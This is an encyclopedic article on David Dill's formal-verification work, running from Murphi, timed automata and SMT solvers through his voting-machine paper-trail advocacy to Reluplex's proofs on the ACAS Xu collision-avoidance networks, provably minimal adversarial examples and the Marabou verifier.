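# David L. Dill on formal verification of neural networks and the Stanford Center for AI Safety

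## Dill's work on hardware, software and voting machines, 1987 to 2017

David L. Dill is a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Stanford University. His field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property on every allowed input. He joined the Stanford faculty in 1987, worked on computer hardware, then on software and the security of voting machines, and retired in 2017. That year he and four colleagues published Reluplex, an early method for proving properties of neural networks, the trained programs behind most of today's AI. Engineers had mostly judged such networks by testing them, and Reluplex showed that properties could be proved for at least small networks in a realistic aircraft system. The International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification gave the method its award in 2024. Stanford lists two earlier awards to Dill from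 the same conference, one in 2008 for the theory of real-time systems and one in 2021 for automated solvers, from which Reluplex was directly developed.

### Proof and testing

Suppose a programmer writes a function that returns the absolute value of an eight-bit whole number, which can range from −128 to 127. If x is negative, the function returns −x; otherwise it returns x. The specification, the precise statement of the property that the system should have, is that the result is never negative. A tester tries 5, −3, 0 and a few dozen other numbers and finds no fault, but the function fails on one of the 256 possible inputs, −128. The range has no +128, so negating −128 overflows and gives −128 again. A specific input on which the property fails is called a counterexample. With 64-bit numbers, only one of about 18 billion billion inputs fails, so random testing would almost never find it.

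A verifier analyzes whole groups of inputs. For x from 0 to 127, the result is x, which is not negative. For x from −127 to −1, the result is between 1 and 127. The property fails only for −128. If the programmer narrows the specification to inputs from −127 to 127, the same reasoning proves that the result is never negative.

A sound verifier never gives a wrong answer, so it must not report a proof if −128 is an allowed input. A complete verifier can always reach an answer, given enough time. Some verifiers are sound but incomplete, such as one that tracks only the range of each variable and not which branch of the program is running. For inputs from −127 to 127, it computes that −x also lies between −127 and 127, cannot rule out a negative result, and stops without an answer, although the property holds.

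A proof also covers no more than its specification does. A function that returns 7 for every input never returns a negative number either.

### Model checking: Murphi and timed automata

Dill's early work was on hardware in which many parts act at once. Errors in such systems often depend on the exact order of events, so the same test may fail once and pass the next time. Edmund Clarke, who supervised Dill's doctorate, and Allen Emerson addressed this problem in 1981 with model checking, which verifies a system by systematically exploring all the states it can reach. In his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Clarke stressed the value of counterexamples, which show the user the sequence of steps that leads to a fault when a specification fails. Some people use model checkers only for these counterexamples. Dill argued in *Model Checking* that formal methods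 had had less influence than their supporters hoped because they required too much labour for an uncertain benefit, and that model checkers automate most of that labour.

Dill and his students built a model checker called Murphi, largely for checking cache-coherence protocols. In a computer with several processors, each processor keeps copies of recently used data in its own small, fast memory, called a cache. If one processor changes its copy, any copies in other caches become out of date. A cache-coherence protocol is the set of messages that keeps the caches in agreement.

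Dill described the procedure in *The Murϕ Verification System* (1996). The user declares variables that describe the system's full state, such as what each cache holds and which messages are in transit, and writes rules, each with a condition and an action. The user also writes invariants, conditions that must hold in every state. Murphi begins in a start state and applies each rule whose condition holds to get the possible next states. It discards any that are already in its table of visited states, tests the invariants on the rest and continues from there. If an invariant fails, Murphi prints the path from the start to the bad state. If no new states remain, the search has covered every state the model can reach.

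In *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol* (1995), Stern and Dill used Murphi to check a published industry standard. The standard defined its protocol in C code, which its developers had already debugged by simulation. The Murphi model ran to 3,700 lines and exposed missing program segments, uninitialised variables and two errors in the protocol's logic. One of the logical errors appears only after a particular sequence of eight steps, in which one processor tries to flush a piece of data while another tries to store it. Random simulation would seldom follow that sequence. Murphi found all the errors in a model with two processors, one cache line each and a single memory address, after a few thousand states and some minutes of computing.

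The largest run covered three processors and 5.8 million states in 6.4 hours and revealed nothing new. Stern and Dill could verify only scaled-down versions of the protocol, so they would not call it correct and regarded formal verification "only as a debugging tool". When an invariant failed, they had to work out whether the protocol or the invariant was wrong, and sometimes they relaxed the invariant. The final conditions still did not fully define coherence.

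Each added component multiplies the number of states, a problem called state explosion, and much of the work on Murphi went into containing it. If two processors are interchangeable, Murphi can treat states that differ only by swapping them as one, which cut the number of states a hundredfold in some protocols. For certain systems, Murphi can record only whether none, one or several components are in a given condition, and so prove a protocol correct for any number of processors. Murphi can also save memory by storing a short signature of each state instead of the state itself. If two states share a signature, Murphi may skip one that contains an error, and Dill and Ulrich Stern worked on keeping the probability of a missed error below a known bound.

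Listing a system's states one by one works only if there are finitely many. A controller that must react within two seconds has infinitely many states, because time is continuous. Dill and Rajeev Alur invented timed automata to handle such systems and set them out in full in 1994. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the model as "now standard". A timed automaton is a finite diagram of locations and transitions with a few clocks, which hold real numbers and all run at the same rate. A transition may have a condition that compares a clock with a whole number, such as x ≤ 2, and it may reset clocks to zero.

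Since the conditions compare clocks only with whole numbers, most differences between clock values don't affect what the system can do. If there is one clock, x, and the largest number in any condition is 2, the values 1.3 and 1.7 satisfy the same conditions, and both next reach 2 as time passes. The values of x fall into six regions: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. With several clocks, a region also fixes the order of their fractional parts, because that order determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For k clocks whose largest constants are c₁ to cₖ, there are at most k! · 2ᵏ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₖ + 2) regions. This bound grows quickly but is finite, so a model checker can explore the regions, though it could never explore every individual time.

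### SMT solvers

Enumeration works better for protocols than for arithmetic, because a single 32-bit register has over four billion possible values. In 1994 Dill and Jerry Burch published a method for checking a pipelined processor, which starts new instructions before finishing earlier ones, against a simpler design that runs them one at a time. The method turns the comparison into a logical formula, and the American Academy credits it with spurring the development of programs that decide such formulas automatically.

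An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a formula true. The "theories" are the rules for the data in the formula, such as integers, real numbers, arrays or strings of bits. To verify a program, the user describes a violation and asks the solver whether one exists. For the absolute-value function, the user asks whether y < 0 is possible when y = x for x ≥ 0 and y = −x for x < 0. If x ≥ 0, then y equals x, which contradicts y < 0. If x < 0, then y is positive, which is also a contradiction. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, which proves that no violation exists for ordinary integers. Under the theory of eight-bit numbers, the same query returns SAT, with x = −128 as the counterexample, so the user has to choose the theory that matches the machine.

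Dill supervised work on several early solvers. He published the Stanford Validity Checker with Clark Barrett and a third colleague in 1996, and its successor, the Cooperating Validity Checker (CVC), with Aaron Stump and Barrett in 2002. Barrett later co-authored Reluplex. Dill also built STP, a solver for bit strings and arrays, with Vijay Ganesh. STP was used in EXE, a tool for finding inputs that crash a program.

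### Voting machines and the paper trail

While this work went on, Dill turned to direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machines, which he believed nobody could verify well enough. American counties were buying these machines, typically touch-screen devices that store votes only in computer memory. In a December 2002 email that circulated with his *Making Democracy Transparent* (2006), Dill wrote that he was "aghast that places are actually using DRE machines with no paper trail". In January 2003 he and others testified against a $20 million purchase by Santa Clara County, the home of Stanford, and he began to circulate a petition, whose text survives as Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*. Signers demanded that every machine provide a voter-verifiable audit trail, meaning a permanent record of each vote that the voter can check before casting it and that nobody can easily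 alter afterwards.

Eighty-eight computer scientists and technologists had signed Dill's petition by the time Government Technology published *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks*, and thousands of people signed later. Dill started VerifiedVoting.org in July 2003 and the Verified Voting Foundation in 2004. Security experts had warned about paperless voting machines for years, but according to Barbara Simons, another critic of the machines, they got little attention before Dill's petition.

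In *Testimony* (2005), given before a Senate committee, Dill based his case for paper on the principle that an election has to convince the losers that they lost. The count must therefore be correct, and the public must be able to know that it is. He asked the senators to imagine voters dictating their choices to a scribe and never seeing what the scribe wrote down. Few people would accept that, and a paperless machine puts the voter in the same position. A recount cannot help because, as Dill explained in Technology Review's *Valid Voting?* (2004), if a voter chooses candidate A and the machine records B, every later count will show a vote for B.

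Everything then depends on the machine being perfect. In *Openness & Security*, slides for a symposium at NIST (the US standards institute), probably in December 2003, Dill argued that no one could establish this. He wrote that programmers cannot remove every bug or guarantee security, and officials cannot confirm which software a given machine is running. An insider could add code that shifts a small share of votes and runs only during the real election, so tests beforehand would find nothing. Banks also depend on computers, but their records name everyone involved in a transaction, and customers can spot errors. A voting system cannot keep such records because it has to discard the link between voter and vote.

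So Dill proposed relying on voters to check their ballots instead of relying on checks of the machine. Each voter inspects a paper ballot, which goes into a locked box. Officials count a random sample by hand and compare it with the machine totals. If the two disagree, the paper ballots prevail.

Dill had by then spent twenty years on formal verification, but he did not think it could replace a paper record. On a slide headed "What software are we running?", he wrote, "Stringent software design/review (even formal verification) doesn't solve the problem". A proof applies to a particular program, and a voter cannot tell whether the machine is running that program. The resolution also lists "logical analysis", along with testing and inspection, among the measures that cannot give reasonable assurance without an audit trail. On the same slides, Dill still called for election equipment to be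 proved reliable and secure before anyone deploys it.

In his autumn 2004 slides, *The Battle for Accountable Voting Systems*, Dill explained why people who trust computers to fly airplanes should not trust them with votes. He argued that failures in safety-critical systems are detectable, that their developers follow standards that makers of voting machines do not, and that their designers do not have to defend them against insiders. His doubts about verified voting software therefore do not carry over directly to the neural networks for aircraft that he later helped to verify.

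Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued the opposing case. ITIF (2007) had already criticised the campaign for paper as part of a "technophobic movement". In October 2008 the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published Dill and Castro's *Point/Counterpoint* on whether the United States should ban paperless voting machines. Castro pointed out that a ballot must be cast as the voter intended, collected as cast and counted as collected, and that a paper trail lets the voter check only the casting. He added that people can lose, steal or alter paper, and that blind voters cannot check a printout unaided. He put the cost of switching every county at more than $1.1 billion. He wanted a formal comparison of risks and costs first, and a rule that required an independent audit trail without prescribing paper. Such a rule would allow cryptographic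 systems that let voters confirm that the final tally includes their ballots.

Dill agreed that paper was only one safeguard, alongside physical security and hand audits. He wanted voters to mark their own ballots and a scanner to read them at the polling place. He was not asking for printers on touch-screen machines, an option he had accepted in 2004. He added that the cryptographic systems were years away and that two of Castro's examples arguably used paper ballots.

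Both men cited the Brennan Center, a legal institute that had studied voting security. Castro quoted its finding that scanners are no harder to attack with malicious software than touch-screen machines. Dill cited its conclusion that one person could swing a close election on paperless machines, while an attack on scanned paper ballots with proper audits would need a much larger team. The findings are compatible because scanners are as easy to corrupt, but auditors can check their counts against the paper ballots. That favours Dill on the central question of whether anyone would notice an attack. Castro still had a fair point about a different attack, in which someone disables the scanner's warning about wrongly marked ballots. A hand count can find those ballots but cannot always reveal what the voter meant.

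In March 2017, Dill wrote *Our Voting System Is Hackable by Foreign Powers* for Scientific American (titled "Our Elections Are Not Secure" in print). By then, about three quarters of American voters used paper ballots, and twenty-six states did some kind of manual audit, but he considered none of the audits adequate. He now asked for audits of every contest in every election, and thought this could be achieved before 2020.

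### From written programs to trained networks

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many networks that function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged. A training procedure sets the weights, often millions of them, by adjusting them until the network does well on a set of examples.

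A neural network can classify examples correctly and still fail on inputs that are nearly identical to them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. For instance, the network may label a photograph correctly but give an absurd label to a copy with changes too faint for a person to notice.

This makes errors harder to repair and correct behavior harder to specify. Stern and Dill could follow an error trace to a missing case in the C code and propose a repair, but an individual weight rarely has a meaning that an engineer could correct. Specification is the bigger obstacle. Engineers can write down at least part of what cache coherence requires, but nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Verifiers of networks therefore work with narrower properties, such as local robustness, which holds if no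 input within a given distance of a chosen input receives a different label.

A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, and each ReLU, like the absolute-value function, has two linear pieces that an SMT solver can treat as separate cases. This reduces infinitely many inputs to finitely many cases, as regions do for a timed automaton. But n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one.

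## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 2017

Dill and his colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories. Four are turns, left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The fifth is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The system's developers computed scores for these advisories in advance for millions of situations and stored them in a table.

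The table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Dropping entries where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still took over 2 GB. That is more than certified aircraft computers can hold, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it varies smoothly between the table's grid points.

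To speed up the calculation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB.

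In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer set out to prove properties of these networks, which Julian and Kochenderfer had also developed. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts any real numbers within its input ranges, so it could still give a wrong advisory between the simulated cases.

Existing verifiers could not verify the collision-avoidance networks. According to Katz and colleagues, the dedicated tools had handled networks with at most about 20 hidden nodes. Another approach considered only regions small enough that every ReLU stayed on one linear piece. A third replaced an infinite region with a finite set of points, and its proofs held only if those points represented the region correctly.

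### Why the problem is hard

Once each ReLU is fixed to one of its two linear pieces, a verifier only has to solve linear equations and inequalities, which computers do quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible combinations of pieces. Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast way of solving the problem would give a fast way of solving every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

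The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

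If all three terms are 0, the maximum is 1 and y is 0. If at least one term is 1, the maximum is 0 and y is 1. One ReLU thus implements "or", and 1 − x implements "not". A last node adds the n clause results, and the query is whether the sum can equal n. It can if and only if the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

This works if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms of every clause add up to 1.5, every clause outputs 1, and even a contradictory formula seems to have a solution. The 2017 paper required max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, which was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. But the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement allows that input. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*,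 reported that the step was faulty and that the later journal version of the paper repaired it. The repair requires the expression to be at least ε/2.

Sälzer and Lange found another gap, which the journal version did not close. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guessed which of its two linear pieces each ReLU is on, then solved the remaining linear problem. Their proof confirms that the problem is NP-complete, and they showed that it is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

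NP-completeness describes the worst case. SMT solvers often do well on NP-complete problems in practice, and Katz and colleagues hoped that networks would also allow many shortcuts.

### How the algorithm works

Reluplex stands for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method is a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities. It keeps a current value for every variable, a lower and an upper bound on each, and a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic ones. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and simplex repairs the violations one at a time. An update changes a non-basic variable directly and recalculates the basic ones. To change a basic variable, simplex first rewrites the equations so that it trades places with a non-basic one, a step called a pivot. If a variable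 is out of bounds and no permitted change to the others would bring it closer, there is no solution.

A ReLU is not linear, so it cannot go into the tableau. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. It first repairs violated bounds as simplex does, treating the two variables as unrelated. Then it picks a ReLU whose output is not max(0, input) and changes one of the two variables to match the other, after a pivot if necessary. This may push another variable out of bounds, and repairing that may violate the ReLU again. After five repairs of the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the input at most 0 and one with the input at least 0. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that a limit of five worked well. The limit also guarantees that the search ends,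 because once Reluplex has split on every ReLU, only ordinary simplex problems remain.

Katz and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives b₁ = x and produces f₁. The second receives b₂ = −x and produces f₂. The output is y = f₁ + f₂. (The paper describes the output as always equal to the input. Its equations actually give the absolute value of x, but the two agree on the inputs used here.) The query asks whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex adds three variables that measure how far each equation is from holding:

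a₁ = b₁ − x

a₂ = b₂ + x

a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

The search starts with every variable at 0 and a₁, a₂ and a₃ as the basic variables. The bounds require all three to be 0.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, update a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is 0.5, but max(0, b₁) is 0 |
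| Repair the first ReLU by updating b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, update a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

Since a₃ is basic, Reluplex cannot set it to 0 directly. In the first pivot, it rewrites the third equation as f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃, which makes f₁ basic and a₃ non-basic. It then sets a₃ to 0, so f₁ becomes 0.5. At the end, every bound and both ReLUs hold, so Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5. It repaired one ReLU once and never split into cases, whereas a solver that enumerated the cases could have had to check four.

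Reluplex also avoids splits by tightening bounds. Suppose the query limited x to at most 0.4. Then b₁ would lie between 0 and 0.4, so the first ReLU would pass its input on unchanged and f₁ would be at most 0.4. Since b₂ would never be positive, f₂ would be 0. The output y could then not exceed 0.4, but the query requires it to be at least 0.5, so the answer would be UNSAT without any split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening often settled all the rest.

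When splits are nested, Reluplex can use a contradiction to skip cases. If it has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth alone caused a contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once without exploring their other cases. SAT and SMT solvers had long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries, each testing whether a particular output of a network could reach a given value. Every solver had four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the others. Its logs showed that it succeeded only where it did not need to split cases. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat answered two each,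 and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. CVC4 descends from the solver that Dill published with Stump and Barrett in 2002. The comparison covered only two networks. Every query was satisfiable, so the comparison measured how fast the solvers find suitable inputs, not how fast they prove that none exist.

The ten properties of ACAS Xu were a harder test. Each query described a violation, so UNSAT meant a proof and SAT a counterexample.

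| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
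| 4. If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft behind it, the network advises a turn | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
| 5. For a close intruder coming from the left, the network's advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5.4 |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the network reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof | 50.1 |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
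| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the network advises "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proof | 27.7 |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the network reports "clear of conflict" (a different network and range from property 6) | 1 | Proof | 5.5 |

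Reluplex produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, counting each network separately. The nested splits averaged no more than 69 deep for any property, although each network has 300 ReLUs. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the 'black box' of machine learning systems*, which quoted Katz and Barrett but not Dill, reported a reduction from 2³⁰⁰ possible cases to about a million.

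The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

Katz and colleagues treated the 35 failures of property 2 differently. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory. If that was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away, and they decided that this was acceptable. They had found a mistake in the specification, as Stern and Dill sometimes had when an invariant failed. Their explanation is plausible, since the property covers only networks whose last advisory was a turn, but it came after the result, and Reluplex could not determine whether the network or the property was wrong.

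The proofs also cover narrower situations than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they would reach each other in less than a second. The proof rules out a "clear of conflict" advisory, but a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly prevent a collision by then.

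### The limits of the proofs

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of pivots. After every 5,000 pivots, the program measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Most runs needed two rebuilds or fewer. Katz and colleagues said that these checks raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness, so an UNSAT answer from the program was strong evidence but not strictly a proof. They proposed replaying the program's solutions in exact arithmetic or having it produce proofs that a separate program could check. Later researchers took up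 the problem of numerical error.

Each property covers a single advisory. A real system issues a new advisory every second while both aircraft keep moving, and a series of sensible turns could still end in a collision. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have ruled this out. They suggested combining Reluplex with existing work on aircraft motion to check whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

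Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which an aircraft following the networks' advisories still collides with the intruder. They analysed the same 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft, working backwards from collisions to see whether any could begin with the intruder out of range. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The result shows that the ten properties were not enough to make the aircraft safe, though it doesn't contradict any of the Reluplex proofs.

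In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57–70% of the turn entries. Julian and colleagues had reported 90–94% for turns with an earlier network. The two results may not be directly comparable, because Boniol and colleagues used tables with nearly four times as many entries. Still, the networks did worst in situations where errors matter most, and a set of ten properties could easily miss such errors.

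Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables and reported that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail on some of them. They concluded that properties proved for the networks can be false for the system that the networks approximate. Their evidence is weaker than it appears. Properties 5 and 7 hold on the tables that correspond to the networks Katz and colleagues tested, and fail only for previous advisories left out of those tests. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the compressed tables that Boniol and colleagues checked record only the winning advisory. Property 8 holds on the relevant table, which supports the view that Reluplex had found an error in the network.

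### Publication and award

The journal version, *Reluplex* (2022), appeared in the February 2022 issue of *Formal Methods in System Design* with a 2021 copyright date. By April 2026, Scopus listed 1,327 citations of the conference paper by Katz and colleagues. In 2024 all five authors received the CAV Award, which carries a shared prize of $10,000. In the award citation, CAV credited them with an algorithm that "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks".

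## Minimal adversarial examples and the Marabou verifier, 2017 to 2026

The ten ACAS Xu properties all depended on knowing how aircraft should avoid each other. Local robustness needs no such knowledge. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues defined a network f as δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ.

The distance ‖x − x₀‖∞, called L∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input. With δ = 0.05, every number may change by up to 0.05 in either direction at the same time. This gives the solver a lower and an upper bound on each number, which simplex already handles. The solver checks whether any input within these bounds gets a different label, which would make it an adversarial example.

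Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs and five distances. At the first input, Reluplex found adversarial examples at distances 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025 or 0.01. The nearest adversarial example is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05 away. A query at the midpoint, 0.0375, would halve that range, and ten successive midpoint queries would narrow it about a thousandfold.

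At the fifth input, the network was robust at all five distances. Proving this took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 but four hours for 0.1, because more ReLUs can be on either of their linear pieces in a larger region. Katz and colleagues expected robustness to vary between inputs and thought engineers would have to set an acceptable threshold for each one.

Katz and colleagues also described global robustness, which covers every input at once rather than five individual inputs. To check it, the solver receives two copies of the network and looks for two inputs within δ of each other whose scores for some label differ by more than ε. Using two copies doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. The group managed such proofs only for small networks.

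### Measuring the smallest adversarial change

Another paper that Dill co-authored used these queries to evaluate attacks and defences. Researchers had proposed many ways of training networks to resist adversarial examples, but others had soon broken most of them. Seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, had already failed. Each had withstood the attacks its inventors tried, but those tests could not rule out that a better attack would succeed.

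In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Nicholas Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill proposed measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead. If an attack finds an example at distance 0.04, the minimum distance is at most 0.04. A proof that no example exists within 0.03 shows that the minimum is above 0.03, whatever attack anyone invents later. Dill's dblp publication list still has the paper under its first title, "Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples".

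The search starts from an image, a wrong target label and an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time. The distance from the image to that example is the initial upper limit, and the initial lower limit is zero. Reluplex then checks whether a closer example exists, and each answer lowers the upper limit or raises the lower one. The search stops when the limits are less than 0.001 apart. From a starting distance of 0.042, that takes about six halvings of the gap.

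Carlini and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and it classified 97% of test images correctly. They trained a second version adversarially, generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. For each network, they ran 90 searches, trying to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine other digits.

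They ran every search with two distance measures, L∞ and L1. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Reluplex had no absolute-value function, so they wrote |x| as max(0, 2x) − x. This added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and the L1 searches were slower. Across both networks and both measures, 189 of the 360 searches finished.

| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Average minimum | Average gap |
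|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column gives the average of the gaps in individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two averages. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.042 is about 4% of the range from black to white.

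The attack usually came close to the minimum, setting aside the second row, where only six searches finished. But in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. The attack improves its example in small steps, and in the worst cases the first steps led away from the nearest example.

To judge adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained adversarially, using the 35 pairs of image and target label for which the L∞ search finished on both. The average minimum distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. They found no sign that the adversarially trained network had learned to resist only the kind of attack used in its training, since the Carlini–Wagner attack came about equally close to the minimum on both networks.

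They concluded that, on small networks at least, adversarial training had increased robustness "against all future attacks". For the cases they measured, this is a much stronger result than a list of failed attacks. But in 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

The 35 cases are also not typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the searches that finished but 0.063 across all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished where an adversarial example was nearby. If the unfinished searches are included, using the best distance found before time ran out, the improvement falls to a factor of about 3.3. Reluplex still rounded its arithmetic, so the minima are not strictly proved.

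Carlini and colleagues argued only that a defence which fails on large problems will probably fail on small ones too, where a verifier can expose it. Their experiment does not show that adversarial training works equally well on large networks. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, described the method as the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, but as too slow for large networks.

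### Marabou

Reluplex was a prototype for fully connected networks with ReLUs. In 2019 its five inventors and eight colleagues replaced it with Marabou, which also repairs violated constraints and splits cases only when necessary. In *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Huang and colleagues extended the method to any function made of linear pieces, such as the maximum of several inputs, which many image classifiers use. Marabou also accepts convolutional networks, whose units each look at a small patch of an image and share their weights.

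Reluplex tightened bounds by looking at one equation or one ReLU at a time, which can lose information. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one unit outputs x + 1, another outputs x + 0.5, and a ReLU in the next layer receives the difference. The first output lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. From these ranges alone, the difference could be from −0.5 to 1.5, so the verifier might have to split the ReLU into two cases. Marabou can also express each unit's bounds in terms of the network's inputs. Then x cancels, which shows that the difference is always 0.5, so the verifier doesn't need to split the ReLU.

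Marabou can also split a query that it fails to solve within a short time limit. It divides the input region into smaller regions and tries each one separately with a longer limit. A counterexample in any region is enough to disprove the property, which is proved only if every region is UNSAT. The regions can be checked in parallel, but splitting can save time even on one processor because smaller regions give tighter bounds.

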